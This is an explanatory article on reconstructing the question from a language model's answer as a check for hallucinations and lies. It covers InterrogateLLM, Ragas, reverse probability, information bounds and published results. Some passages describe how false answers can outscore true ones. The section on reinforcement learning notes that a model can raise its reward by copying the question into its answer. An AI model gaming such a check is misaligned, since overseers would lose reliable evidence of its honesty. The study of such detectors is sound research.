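# Reconstructing the question from the answer as a check on honesty and faithfulness

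## What is the check, and what is it meant to catch?

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently, and readers often have no reference answer to compare them with. Reconstructing the question from the answer is one way to flag suspect answers without a reference. After a model answers a question, the same model or another one, called the reconstructor, sees only the answer and guesses the question. If this guess, the reconstructed question, is very different from the original, the answer is suspect. The reconstruction score measures how closely the two questions match.

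Three replies to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" illustrate the check. A reconstructor with ordinary geographical knowledge would probably guess the real question from "Canberra". It would more likely guess "What is the largest city in Australia?" from the false reply "Sydney", and the mismatch reveals the error. The third reply is evasive, meaning it avoids giving the information without openly declining to: "Australians have argued about that for generations, and every city has its merits." A plausible guess here is "Which Australian city is the best to live in?", which also doesn't match the real question.

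The check works in that example, but it can fail because it measures whether an answer identifies its question, not whether the answer is true. If the false reply had been a full sentence, "The capital of Australia is Sydney," almost any reconstructor would recover the question, because the answer contains most of its words. This copied wording, called leakage, makes the question recoverable whatever the quality of the answer. An honest abstention such as "I don't know" scores badly even though it contains nothing false, because it could follow any question.

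### The procedure

Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024) built the best-known version, *InterrogateLLM*, to detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported claims that a model states as fact. They took the idea from police interviews, which interrogators repeat because people who lie tend to contradict themselves. Yehuda and colleagues concede that some liars stay consistent and some honest witnesses misremember.

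1. The first model receives a few worked examples, each a question with its answer, and then the real question. It writes an answer. In one of the test tasks every question has the form "What is the capital of x?"; in another the model must name the cast of a film from its title and year.
2. The program hides the question. It flips the worked examples so that each answer comes before its question, and it puts the new answer at the end. The real question appears nowhere in this second prompt.
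3. The reconstructor continues the pattern by writing a question. It does so five times, at a rising temperature (a setting that makes the choice of words more random), from 0.6 on the first attempt to 0.92 on the last. With three reconstructors instead of one, the program collects fifteen guesses.
4. An embedding model turns the real question and every guess into vectors, long lists of numbers that point in similar directions when two texts have similar meanings. The reconstruction score is the average cosine of the angle between the real question's vector and those of the guesses.
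5. If the score falls below a threshold, which Yehuda and colleagues set at 0.91, the program flags the answer as a hallucination.

In symbols, with $e(\cdot)$ for the embedding, $q$ for the real question and $q'_1,\dots,q'_n$ for the guesses:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(e(q),\,e(q'_i)\big)$$

Two details of this design affect what the score can mean. First, the flipped examples tell the reconstructor what kind of question to expect. If they are all about capital cities, the reconstructor may turn even the bare answer "Sydney" into "What is the capital of Australia?", since no other country fits, and the false answer then passes. Second, Yehuda and colleagues chose the threshold using a separate collection of question pairs, not true and false answers. They picked the value that best separated pairs with similar meanings from pairs without. A score under 0.91 is therefore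 evidence that two questions differ in meaning. Concluding that the answer is false takes a further inference, which rests on the premise that a hallucinated answer diverges from the correct one and makes the reconstructed question diverge too.

### Two ways of scoring

Some methods, including InterrogateLLM, generate a question and measure its similarity to the original. Es, James and colleagues (2023) include another such method in *Ragas*, a toolkit for evaluating systems that look up documents and answer from them. They prompt a model with a demonstration of the task and have it write a question that fits the given answer. The score is again an average of cosines between embeddings. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, generate a single instruction from the reply and score it by shared words, using F1. This is the harmonic mean of precision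 (the share of words in the guess that also occur in the original) and recall (the share of words in the original that also occur in the guess).

Word-overlap F1 can give a wrong guess more than half marks because it shares wording with the original question. Suppose the original is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the guess is "What is the largest city in Australia?" With articles left out, as Wang and colleagues do, three words match, so precision is 3/6, recall is 3/5, and F1 is about 0.55. Embeddings can also mislead because they place related things close together. Wang and colleagues point out that "New York City" and "Los Angeles" get similar vectors, though a question about one is not a question about the other.

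The other family generates nothing. It takes the real question and computes the reverse probability, $P(q \mid a)$, which is the probability that a model gives to the question $q$ when shown the answer $a$. (The forward probability, $P(a \mid q)$, is the usual direction.) A language model reads text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and gives each one a probability in view of what precedes it, so the computation is a sum over the tokens of the question:

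$$\log P(q \mid a) = \sum_{t} \log P(q_t \mid a, q_1, \dots, q_{t-1})$$

Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, obtain this number in two ways. They give an ordinary model the answer and prompt it to predict the question. They also train a model from scratch only on text with its tokens in reverse order, so that answers come before questions.

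The choice between the families is partly practical, because reverse probability requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which many commercial services withhold, while generating a question requires only the ability to send a prompt. A generated question is also just one of many that might fit the answer. Wang and colleagues justify using a single one by assuming that the plausible instructions cluster tightly around it, which is reasonable for a detailed page of text but doubtful for a one-word reply. Reverse probability accounts for the spread, so if ten questions fit an answer equally well, each gets about a tenth of the probability. But it depends on exact wording, and a long or oddly phrased question gets a low probability even when its meaning is obvious from the answer. It is therefore safest for comparing several answers to the same question, since the wording is then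 the same for all of them.

### Truth, honesty, relevance and faithfulness

People have proposed the check, or something close to it, as a test of several properties. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines two of these. A system is truthful if everything it states is true, and honest if it believes everything it states. A system is undeluded if all its beliefs are true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but a truthful system need not be honest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same distinction among failures, using "dishonesty" for assertions that contradict the system's beliefs and "incompetence" for the failure to form accurate beliefs.

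In the Ragas toolkit, Es and colleagues define an answer as relevant if it directly addresses the question, and as faithful to a source if its claims can be inferred from that source. They measure faithfulness by splitting the answer into separate statements and calculating the fraction that the source supports. A faithful answer can still be false if the source is wrong.

In each row of the following table, one property fails and the other three hold. The model is always asked to name the capital of Australia, and it has a text to consult.

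| Text supplied | What the model believes | Its reply | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty atlas that gives Sydney as the capital | Sydney | "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | Truth |
| A correct atlas | Sydney | "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | Honesty |
| A correct atlas that also lists the six states | Canberra | "Australia has six states." | Relevance |
| An almanac of 1920, when the government sat in Melbourne | Canberra | "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | Faithfulness |

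A reconstructor that sees only the replies would recover the original question in every row but the third.

Several properties can also fail together. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI weather reporter that learns its station's wind gauge has jammed and now always shows "no wind". If it kept answering "no wind" during a gale, the answer would be relevant and faithful to the station's report, but neither true nor honest.

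Honesty is the hardest of the four to check from an answer alone, because it is a relation between a statement and a belief, and the belief has to be measured. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) first questions a model under pressure, in a situation where a false statement would serve some other goal, and then measures its belief by asking about the same fact several times in a neutral way. It counts a lie when the statement made under pressure contradicts the belief. Evasion is a separate category, because an evasive answer doesn't contradict the belief. The reconstruction procedure has no step like the neutral questioning, so it can detect a lie indirectly at most. If the same model does both passes, knows that Australia's capital is Canberra, and says "Sydney" under pressure, it may use that knowledge to interpret "Sydney" in the second pass and reconstruct a different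 question. This requires an answer terse enough for the model's knowledge to affect the reconstruction.

The inventors of different versions of the check disagree about what it measures. Yehuda and colleagues read a low score as a sign of falsehood. *Response Relevancy*, the documentation page for the Ragas toolkit's measure, describes nearly the same computation but says that it does not evaluate factual accuracy. In its example, the question asks where France is and what its capital is. The score drops because the reply "France is in western Europe" leads to guesses about location only. Wang and colleagues use their score as a general measure of quality and argue that it sometimes reflects factual errors too. For example, if a model names pandas as the animal that symbolises the United States, the reconstructed instruction may be about China.

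Ragas also has a rule unrelated to reconstruction. *All for law and law for all* (2025), a study of legal research software, explains that the program multiplies the score by zero when it detects a non-committal answer. "I don't know" counts as non-committal, as do vague and evasive replies, so a user who sees a zero cannot tell whether the answer honestly admitted ignorance or evaded the question.

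### Three older ideas

The noisy channel comes from information theory. In 1948 Claude Shannon described communication as a message passing through a channel that garbles it, so that the receiver must work out which message most plausibly produced the garbled version. Around 1990 researchers at IBM applied this to translation. To put a French sentence $f$ into English, they looked for the English sentence $e$ with the highest product $P(f \mid e)\,P(e)$, where the first factor measures how well $e$ explains the French and the second how natural $e$ is as English. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$, the product is $P(q \mid a)\,P(a)$. By Bayes' rule, ranking answers to one question by this product gives the same order as ranking them by $P(a \mid q)$, provided that all the probabilities come from one consistent model. In practice they come from different models or prompts and are inconsistent,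 so scoring by the product can add information. The reconstruction check keeps only the first factor, whereas noisy-channel scoring usually keeps both.

Back-translation means translating a translated text back into its original language. A researcher who can't read Thai can check a Thai translation of an English questionnaire by having a second translator turn it back into English, then comparing the two English texts. This is a round trip, a transformation followed by its inverse, as is going from a question to an answer and back to a question. Machine translation engineers also use the term for translating real sentences from the target language into the source language to create training pairs.

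Cycle consistency requires that if $G$ turns $x$ into $y$, and $F$ goes the other way, the round trip $F(G(x))$ should end close to $x$. A training program can penalise the distance between them. The idea became widely known in 2017 through image models that learned to turn photographs of horses into zebras and back without any pairs of matching photographs. The requirement tests only whether $F$ reverses $G$, so both maps can be wrong and still meet it perfectly, as when $G$ replaces Canberra with Sydney and $F$ replaces Sydney with Canberra.

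### Measures of success

Researchers test a detector on answers they already know to be good or bad. The AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises how well a score separates the two groups across all possible thresholds. Here, it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad answer has a lower reconstruction score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

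Balanced accuracy is measured at one fixed threshold, and it averages the share of bad answers that the detector flags and the share of good answers that it lets through. Ordinary accuracy misleads when one group is much larger. If 90 answers in 100 are false, a detector that flags everything is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%. A score with a good AUC can also have a balanced accuracy near 50% if the threshold is badly chosen. When a test set contains no bad answers, neither AUC nor balanced accuracy can be computed, which leaves only ordinary accuracy.

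In best-of-N selection, a model writes N replies to the same question, and the user receives the one the score ranks highest. Researchers then compare the quality of the selected replies with that of replies chosen another way. Selection needs no threshold because the score only has to put the candidates in the right order, but if all N are false, the selected one is false too.

In reinforcement learning the score becomes a reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. Wang and colleagues use a method called GRPO, which draws a group of replies to each prompt (eight in their set-up) and compares each reward with the others in the group. Yerram and colleagues derive the result of training with the logarithm of the reverse probability as the reward and a limit on how far the new model can move from the old one. The new model would give each answer a probability proportional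 to $P(a \mid q)\,P(q \mid a)^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is larger when the limit is looser. Answers that make their question easier to infer would become more probable relative to others. Unlike best-of-N selection, training on a reward changes the model, and the model can raise its reward by copying the question into the answer.

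## What does a high reconstruction score measure?

A reconstruction score rises when an answer points to one question and away from others. Bayes' rule shows how the reverse probability does this. There are two ways to write the probability that a question $q$ and an answer $a$ occur together: $P(q \mid a)\,P(a)$ and $P(a \mid q)\,P(q)$. Setting them equal and dividing by $P(a)$ gives

$$P(q \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid q)\,P(q)}{P(a)}$$

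Here $P(q)$ is how often people ask the question, and $P(a)$ is how often the model gives this answer across everything people ask. For competing answers to one question, $P(q)$ is the same, so the reverse probability ranks them by the ratio $P(a \mid q)/P(a)$. An answer ranks high if the model gives it much more often to this question than to questions in general. Both probabilities in the ratio measure how often the model gives the answer, not whether the answer is true.

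### The penalty on common answers

Some systems mix the two directions, giving the forward log-probability a weight of $1-\lambda$ and the reverse one a weight of $\lambda$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Replacing the reverse term by Bayes' rule simplifies the mixture:

$$(1-\lambda)\log P(a \mid q) + \lambda \log P(q \mid a) = \log P(a \mid q) - \lambda \log P(a) + \lambda \log P(q)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given question, so it can't affect the ranking. The ranking therefore depends on the forward score minus a penalty for answers that are common whatever people ask.

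Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, derived this identity while trying to stop their chatbot from giving generic replies. After training on 20 million exchanges from film subtitles, it ranked "I don't know" first as a reply to "What are you doing?", "what is your name?" and "How old are you?" For the name question, "I don't know" had an average log-probability of −0.91, against −1.55 for "My name is Robert." The penalty lowers the score of such replies because they are probable after almost any question. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, reach the same formula for a model that reads text from right to left. They also state a proposition that the mixed score penalises hallucinated answers, but it assumes that the question is harder to reconstruct from a hallucinated answer.

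The penalty doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" and "Canberra" a probability of 0.3 each, both when asked for Australia's capital and when asked for its largest city. Across all questions, "Sydney" makes up 4 in 1,000 of its answers and "Canberra" 1 in 1,000. With $\lambda = 1/2$, the mixture divides each forward probability by the square root of the answer's overall frequency, so "Canberra" scores twice as high as "Sydney" on both questions, even though "Sydney" is the correct answer for the largest city.

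The same substitution clarifies the training result that Yerram and colleagues derived, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to $P(a \mid q)\,P(q \mid a)^{\alpha}$. If all the probabilities come from one consistent model, this is proportional to $P(a \mid q)^{1+\alpha}/P(a)^{\alpha}$. The numerator only sharpens the model's existing preferences, as lowering its temperature would. Yerram and colleagues show that using the forward probability as the reward would do only this. The reverse direction adds the denominator, which again penalizes common answers.

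The score can therefore provide evidence about whether the answer is true only if the reconstructor has information that the answering model did not use. The reconstructor may be a larger model or have documents to consult. It may even be the same model, if the answer was an unlucky random draw that doesn't reflect the information the model has.

Another possibility is a model trained on the same text in reverse. Yin and colleagues trained forward and reverse models with the same architecture, vocabulary and data. In theory both should converge on the same probabilities for any text, but in practice they did not. The larger forward model answered 57% of TriviaQA trivia questions correctly, and its reverse counterpart answered 39%. Yet the reverse model could fill in the name before "is the author of Harry Potter", the kind of inverted fact that forward models often miss. A reverse model can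 help despite answering fewer questions correctly, because it makes different mistakes. This advantage would presumably shrink if both models came closer to their shared optimum.

A reconstructor can also have learned fewer facts than the answering model. One that has wrongly learned that Sydney is Australia's capital would score "Sydney" above "Canberra". Any effect of facts on the score therefore depends on what the reconstructor has learned.

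### Mutual information and its lower bound

Information theory has a unit for how strongly an answer points to its question. The pointwise mutual information of a question and an answer is

$$\log_2 \frac{P(q \mid a)}{P(q)} = \log_2 \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)}$$

and its unit is the bit. Each bit means that seeing the answer has doubled the probability of the question. The average over all pairs of questions and answers is the mutual information:

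$$I(Q;A) = \sum_{q,a} P(q,a)\,\log_2\frac{P(q,a)}{P(q)\,P(a)} = H(Q) - H(Q \mid A)$$

The entropy $H(Q)$ is the uncertainty about the question before anyone sees the answer, and it equals 2 bits when four questions are equally likely. $H(Q \mid A)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. In *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018) used mutual information to measure how informative a chatbot's replies are. They wanted replies specific to the query and tested for relevance and diversity.

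Nobody can calculate the exact value for ordinary language, because it requires the true $P(q \mid a)$. A reconstructor supplies an approximation, $R(q \mid a)$. Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, showed that any approximation gives a lower bound. The exact relation is

$$I(Q;A) = H(Q) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 R(q \mid a)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(P(\cdot \mid a)\,\|\,R(\cdot \mid a)\big)\big]$$

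where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the reconstructor's probabilities are from the true ones. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. Dropping it leaves the bound:

$$I(Q;A) \ge H(Q) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 R(q \mid a)\big]$$

The last term is the average reconstruction score in its reverse-probability form. A high average therefore guarantees that the answers carry a lot of information about their questions, but a low average could mean either that the answers are uninformative or that the reconstructor is poor at inferring the questions from them.

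Barber and Agakov also connect the bound to guessing. If the reconstructor draws a question at random according to $R$, its chance of drawing the right one is at least 2 to the power of the average score, so an average of −2 means a chance of at least one in four. This relates scoring by generated question to scoring by reverse probability, although measuring a generated question's similarity to the original also gives credit for near misses.

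### Four questions with one answer

Suppose people ask two models only the four questions below, each equally often. The true answer to each is 1969. One model always tells the truth, and the other gives a different wrong year for each question.

| Question | Truthful model | Wrong-year model | What happened in the wrong year |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did people first land on the Moon? | 1969 | 1961 | The first human flew in space |
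| When was the Woodstock festival? | 1969 | 1967 | The Monterey Pop festival |
| When did Concorde first fly? | 1969 | 1976 | Concorde's first commercial flight |
| When did the Beatles release *Abbey Road*? | 1969 | 1970 | The Beatles released *Let It Be* |

Before the answer, the uncertainty about the question is 2 bits. The truthful model's "1969" leaves all four questions equally likely, so the uncertainty is still 2 bits and the answer carries 0 bits of information about the question. Answers from a model that always replied "I don't know", or always replied "1492", would also carry 0 bits. Each answer from the wrong-year model corresponds to exactly one question, so it removes all the uncertainty and carries 2 bits, the maximum.

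A reconstructor fitted to examples of the wrong-year model's questions and answers can reach this maximum, even though the model's answers are always wrong. It learns that "1961" goes with the Moon landing, and it gives that question a probability of 1. The average score is then $\log_2 1 = 0$, and the bound is exactly 2 bits. For the truthful model, whose answers are always right, a fitted reconstructor can do no better than give each question a probability of 1/4. Its average score is −2, and the bound is 0 bits, the same as for a model that gives no answers.

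A similar difficulty arises in paying people for reviews that nobody can verify. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, propose paying each reviewer according to the mutual information between her report and another reviewer's. Random reports earn nothing under this scheme. More generally, a reviewer can't gain by distorting what she observed, because processing a signal never adds information about anything else. But consistent relabelling doesn't reduce her pay. If all reviewers write "good" for "bad" and "bad" for "good", their reports carry the same information and earn the same amount. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no payment scheme can always pay more for honesty than for relabelling without prior knowledge of what the reviewers are likely to observe. *Carrot and Stick* (2024),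 another study of such schemes, also notes that distinguishing the two requires additional knowledge of this kind.

Kong and Schoenebeck consider relabelling an unnatural and risky strategy for human reviewers. A language model that merely makes mistakes also has no obvious reason to follow a consistent code of wrong years, so the example probably doesn't show how models usually fail, though a score can't rule it out. But a reviewer can only distort the observation she has made, while a language model is given the question itself, so its false answers can carry more information about the question than the true answers do.

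Maximal mutual information doesn't guarantee usefulness in other fields either. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) examines programs that re-encode images without losing any information, so they all achieve the highest possible mutual information between image and encoding. A simple classifier could recognise the images more easily from some of the encodings than from the raw pixels, and less easily from others.

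### A reconstructor that knows the dates

The outcome changes if the reconstructor is fixed in advance, has the correct dates, and is not limited to the four questions in the table. If it is limited to those four, "1961" fits each of them equally badly. The reconstructor then gives each question a probability of 25%, just as it does for "1969", so the truthful and wrong-year models tie. InterrogateLLM's worked examples can weaken the check in this way because they show the reconstructor what kind of question to expect.

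The reconstructor's candidates also need to include questions that the wrong years would answer correctly. Suppose there are eight candidates: the four questions in the table and one about each event in the last column. People still ask only the original four. When the reconstructor is shown "1961", it gives 93% to the question about the first human in space and 1% to each of the other seven. When it is shown "1969", it gives 24% to each of the four questions with that answer and 1% to each of the rest.

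| | Truthful model | Wrong-year model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the real question | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Average score, in bits | −2.06 | −6.64 |
| Lower bound on the information, in bits | −0.06 | −4.64 |
| Actual information, in bits | 0 | 2 |

Truth is now favored by a factor of 24. The bounds are negative, so they are useless as estimates of the information, but they rank the two models correctly.

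The relation between the score and the divergence shows where the improvement comes from. Rearranging it gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 R(q \mid a)\big] = -H(Q \mid A) - \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(P(\cdot \mid a)\,\|\,R(\cdot \mid a)\big)\big]$$

The remaining uncertainty, $H(Q \mid A)$, still favours the wrong-year model by 2 bits. But the divergence is 6.64 bits for that model and only 0.06 for the truthful one, which is enough to put the truthful model ahead. All the information about truth is in the divergence, which measures how badly the reconstructor predicts the answering model's habits. Making the reconstructor better at predicting those habits therefore removes that information.

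Barber and Agakov's algorithm does this by alternating between adjusting the encoder, which corresponds to the answering model, and refitting the decoder, which corresponds to the reconstructor. Zhang and colleagues also train both directions together. By contrast, An, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Search*, keep their reconstructor frozen while they train a program that searches for information.

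Scores aren't comparable between questions, even when the reconstructor is well informed. The correct answer to the question about the first human in space, "1961", scores 0.93, while the correct answer to the question about the Moon landing, "1969", scores 0.24. A threshold of 0.5 would flag all four of the truthful model's answers as false, even though each scores higher than the wrong year given to the same question.

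Yerram and colleagues prove that reverse scoring can remove every wrong answer in a simplified world. Questions and answers there are strings of words, and a list links each question to its true answers. The argument runs as follows:

1. The answering model confuses questions that differ in a single word. Asked about the capital of Australia, it may give an answer that is true of Austria.
2. The reverse model is also imperfect. It confuses answers that differ in a single word, but it doesn't confuse questions.
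3. By assumption, the true answers to any two different questions differ in more than one word.
4. The answer about Austria is therefore too far from every true answer about Australia for the reverse model to link it to the Australian question. Its reverse probability is zero.
5. Multiplying the forward probability by a power of the reverse probability eliminates the wrong answer and leaves only true ones.

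The reverse model succeeds because it uses the list of true pairs without making the answering model's mistake. But step 3 makes a strong assumption. The four questions about 1969 violate it because they all have the same answer. Bare names also violate it, because "Canberra" and "Vienna" differ in only one word. Yerram and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions don't capture the complexity of real questions and answers. Their simplified world also contains only one kind of error, in which the wrong answer is a true answer to some other question.

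### One false claim in two wordings

Answering "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Sydney" is an error of that kind, because "Sydney" correctly answers many other questions. The full sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" makes the same false claim but doesn't correctly answer any question.

Suppose that one question in 10,000 asks for Australia's capital, counting all phrasings as the same question. The model then replies "Canberra" half the time, "Sydney" a tenth of the time, and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" another tenth. The remaining replies don't matter here. Overall, "Canberra" makes up one answer in 10,000 and "Sydney" one in 1,000, since people also ask about the largest city, the opera house and the 2000 Olympics. Almost no other question produces the full sentence. Bayes' rule gives these reverse probabilities:

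| Answer | True? | $P(a \mid q)$ | $P(a)$ | $P(q \mid a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | Yes | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| "Sydney" | No | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | No | 0.1 | About 0.00001 | Close to 1 |

The two false answers are equally probable after this question, but the longer one scores about a hundred times higher because it almost never follows other questions. It also scores about twice as high as the true answer, so best-of-N selection by reverse probability among the three would give the user the longer false answer.

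A reconstructor with more knowledge could lower the score for "Sydney" to below 0.01, because the word correctly answers several other questions. The extra knowledge would hardly affect the score for the full sentence, which has no such competing questions. The most likely alternative is perhaps a request for an example of a common mistake about geography, and people seldom ask for that. An and colleagues hide their program's final response from the reconstructor because responses often restate the question. They instead reconstruct the question from the record of searches, on the hypothesis that a good record preserves everything needed to recover it.

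Longer answers make this problem worse. Yin and colleagues point out that

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(Q \mid A) = H(A) - H(Q)$$

so when answers vary more than questions, as long answers usually do, it is easier to infer the question from the answer than the answer from the question. They conclude that reverse scoring is better at telling correct answers from hallucinated ones. The equation doesn't support that step on its own. A page of false reasoning about a problem can identify the problem as clearly as a page of correct reasoning. Both then have reverse probabilities close to 1, and the score has little left with which to separate them.

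### Truth and recoverability

Recoverability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. A true answer can be hard to trace to its question because it fits many others, while a false answer can be easy to trace because it contains its question or follows a code that the reconstructor has learned. The score is still evidence of truth when true answers are distinctive and false answers are short and fit some other question better. The more often real errors take that form, the more useful the score is. The examples below assume a reconstructor that has the relevant facts and considers a wide range of questions.

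| | The question is recoverable | The question is not recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| **True answer** | "The capital of Australia is Canberra", when the question asks for the capital | "1969", when the question asks for the year of the first Moon landing |
| **False answer** | "The capital of Australia is Sydney", when the question asks for the capital | "Sydney", when the question asks for the capital |

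## Does it catch invented facts and lies?

The check catches many invented facts, but in most published comparisons it has done only slightly better than asking the model the same question several times and seeing whether the answers agree. Its best-known results come from Yehuda and colleagues, who tested InterrogateLLM on answers from GPT-3 and two sizes of Meta's 2023 model Llama-2, all of which have since been replaced by far better models. These tests don't show whether the check catches lies, because they established whether an answer was false, not whether the model had the correct answer and gave a different one.

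### Films, books and capitals

Yehuda and colleagues asked the models to give the casts of 3,000 films from their titles and years, the authors and publication years of 3,000 books from their titles, and the capitals of 181 countries. A program then compared the answers with public databases. For films, it divided the number of names in both cast lists by the number in either, and counted the answer as a hallucination if the result was under 80%.

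InterrogateLLM flagged an answer when its reconstruction score fell below 0.91. One sentence in the paper reverses this rule, but the paper's algorithm is correct. The main comparison was with SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 detector that asks the same question several more times and has a model judge whether the new answers support each sentence of the first one. A cruder baseline measured only the similarity between the embeddings of the question and the answer, without any reconstruction. The table gives the AUC of each method.

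| Answering model | Task | False answers | Same model reconstructs | Three models reconstruct | SelfCheckGPT | Question–answer similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Films | 37% | 0.817 | 0.818 | 0.782 | 0.709 |
| GPT-3 | Books | 38% | 0.709 | 0.710 | 0.685 | 0.530 |
| Llama-2 7B | Films | 87% | 0.823 | 0.874 | 0.820 | 0.770 |
| Llama-2 7B | Books | 66% | 0.761 | 0.822 | 0.784 | 0.641 |
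| Llama-2 7B | Capitals | 25% | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.963 | 0.950 |
| Llama-2 13B | Films | 72% | 0.801 | 0.842 | 0.794 | 0.728 |
| Llama-2 13B | Books | 58% | 0.771 | 0.807 | 0.751 | 0.600 |
| Llama-2 13B | Capitals | 60% | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.934 | 0.966 |

GPT-3 made no mistakes on the capitals, so its AUC can't be calculated for them. InterrogateLLM wrongly flagged between 0.6% and 1.7% of those correct answers, depending on which model reconstructed the question.

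InterrogateLLM's most impressive result was on Llama-2 7B's answers about films, where it reached an AUC of 0.874 against SelfCheckGPT's 0.820, and a balanced accuracy of 0.813 against 0.634. But this took three reconstructors. When Llama-2 7B reconstructed the questions alone, the AUC was 0.823, practically the same as SelfCheckGPT's, though the balanced accuracy was still much higher at 0.750. That gap in balanced accuracy must come from the thresholds, so AUC is the fairer comparison. In an extreme case of the same problem, the crude baseline had an AUC of 0.770 on these answers but a balanced accuracy of 0.501, no better than guessing, because the threshold of 0.91 didn't suit it.

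Most of the gain over SelfCheckGPT seems to come from using different models. With one guess from each of the three reconstructors, the AUC on films for Llama-2 7B was 0.840. Five guesses each raised it to 0.853, and adding the rising temperature brought it to 0.874. Across all pairings of models, the rising temperature added only 0.01 on films and less on books, and it slightly lowered the result on capitals.

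Yehuda and colleagues also looked at why SelfCheckGPT missed hallucinations. Its extra answers often repeated the first answer's mistake, which made the mistake look like a stable fact. Reconstructing the question is a different task, so it may not trigger the same mistake.

The method suits films particularly well because few films share even three or four actors. A correct cast therefore points to one film, and an invented cast points to another film or to none. An author and a year are less specific. Given "The author is Carlo D'Este, and it was published in 1991", a reconstructor may fail to identify the book even though the answer is correct. The three-model version did worse on books than on films for all three answering models, which fits this explanation, though the errors in the two tasks may also have differed in kind.

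Capitals should suit the method too, since each country has one capital and hardly any two share a name. But the high figures there are less informative than they look, because comparing the question directly with the answer also gave an AUC of 0.950 or more. Most of the false answers must therefore have been recognisable without reconstruction. A confusion like "Sydney" for Canberra would probably be harder to catch, because both cities suggest Australia. Oddly, the smaller model got only 25% of capitals wrong, while Llama-2 13B got 60% wrong. Some of those answers may have been malformed rather than wrong about the city.

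The film grading may also count incomplete answers as hallucinations. The reference answer that Yehuda and colleagues print for *Jumanji* has 26 names. A model that correctly named only the five leading actors would overlap with that list by 5/26, or 19%, and the program would record a hallucination, though a reconstructor would easily recognise the film. Some of Llama-2 7B's 87% may therefore be incomplete lists rather than inventions, and the check would then be marked wrong for passing answers that contain nothing false.

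### Shared answers, matching errors and half-truths

Yehuda and colleagues acknowledge that the method can flag a true answer when many questions share it, as with "1969" for the Moon landing.

They also saw a model invent an answer and then reconstruct the original question from it. If a model wrongly associates an actor with a film, it can get from the actor to the film and back again. Using several models to reconstruct the question reduced the problem, because a second model is less likely to share the false association. This should help least with popular misconceptions, which different models can all learn from the same kinds of text.

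Half-truths are even harder to catch. In one case a model gave the complete cast of a film plus one actor who wasn't in it. The reconstructor correctly recovered the film, so the invented actor went unnoticed. The AUC figures hardly reflect this weakness, because the grading rule misses the same kind of error. One extra name on a complete list of $n$ actors gives an overlap of $n/(n+1)$, which is at least 80% for any cast of four or more, so the program grades the answer as correct and counts InterrogateLLM's acceptance of it as a success.

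### When the reconstructor is at fault

A low score can also mean that the answer was right and the reconstructor failed. Berglund and colleagues described one cause in 2023, the reversal curse. A model that has learned a fact from sentences of the form "A is B" often can't infer that B is A. GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but usually couldn't name her son when given only her name. A model that correctly answers a question about Cruise's mother may therefore fail to reconstruct the question from its answer. The problem is probably worst for facts about obscure people and books, which the training text may state in only one order.

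*Reverse Question Answering* (Balepur et al., 2024) tested this second pass on its own by giving 16 models an answer and asking for a question it would correctly answer. The models were much less accurate at this than at ordinary question answering when the answer was a number, but slightly more accurate when it was a name or other text. A low reconstruction score is therefore weaker evidence against a date or quantity than against a name.

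The models could often answer their own faulty questions correctly, so missing knowledge doesn't explain all of these failures. For example, a model asked to write a question whose answer is 12 might write one whose answer is 14, then correctly answer 14 when asked it separately. This suggests that InterrogateLLM could also have the model answer each reconstructed question, and discard the question if the result differs from the answer being checked. This would require another model call for each reconstructed question, and it wouldn't help when the model repeats its mistake.

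### Reverse validation

*A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (Yang, Sun and Wan, 2023) applied a similar idea to whole passages before InterrogateLLM. The method treats a language model as a database in which a correct description should lead back to the thing it describes. ChatGPT first writes a short encyclopedia article about, say, a person. A second prompt turns the article into a question about that person that omits the name. ChatGPT then answers the question, and the article passes if the answer exactly matches the original name.

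Leaving out the name prevents leakage, and requiring an exact match avoids the partial credit that a near miss would get from comparing embeddings. But one false date in an otherwise accurate biography would rarely stop anyone from identifying its subject. Yang and colleagues' second variant handles such errors better. They turn the article into a numbered list of features, then ask for something that fits them and the percentage of features it satisfies. The article passes only if the name matches and the percentage is above 90, so with ten or fewer features, a single mismatch is enough to fail it.

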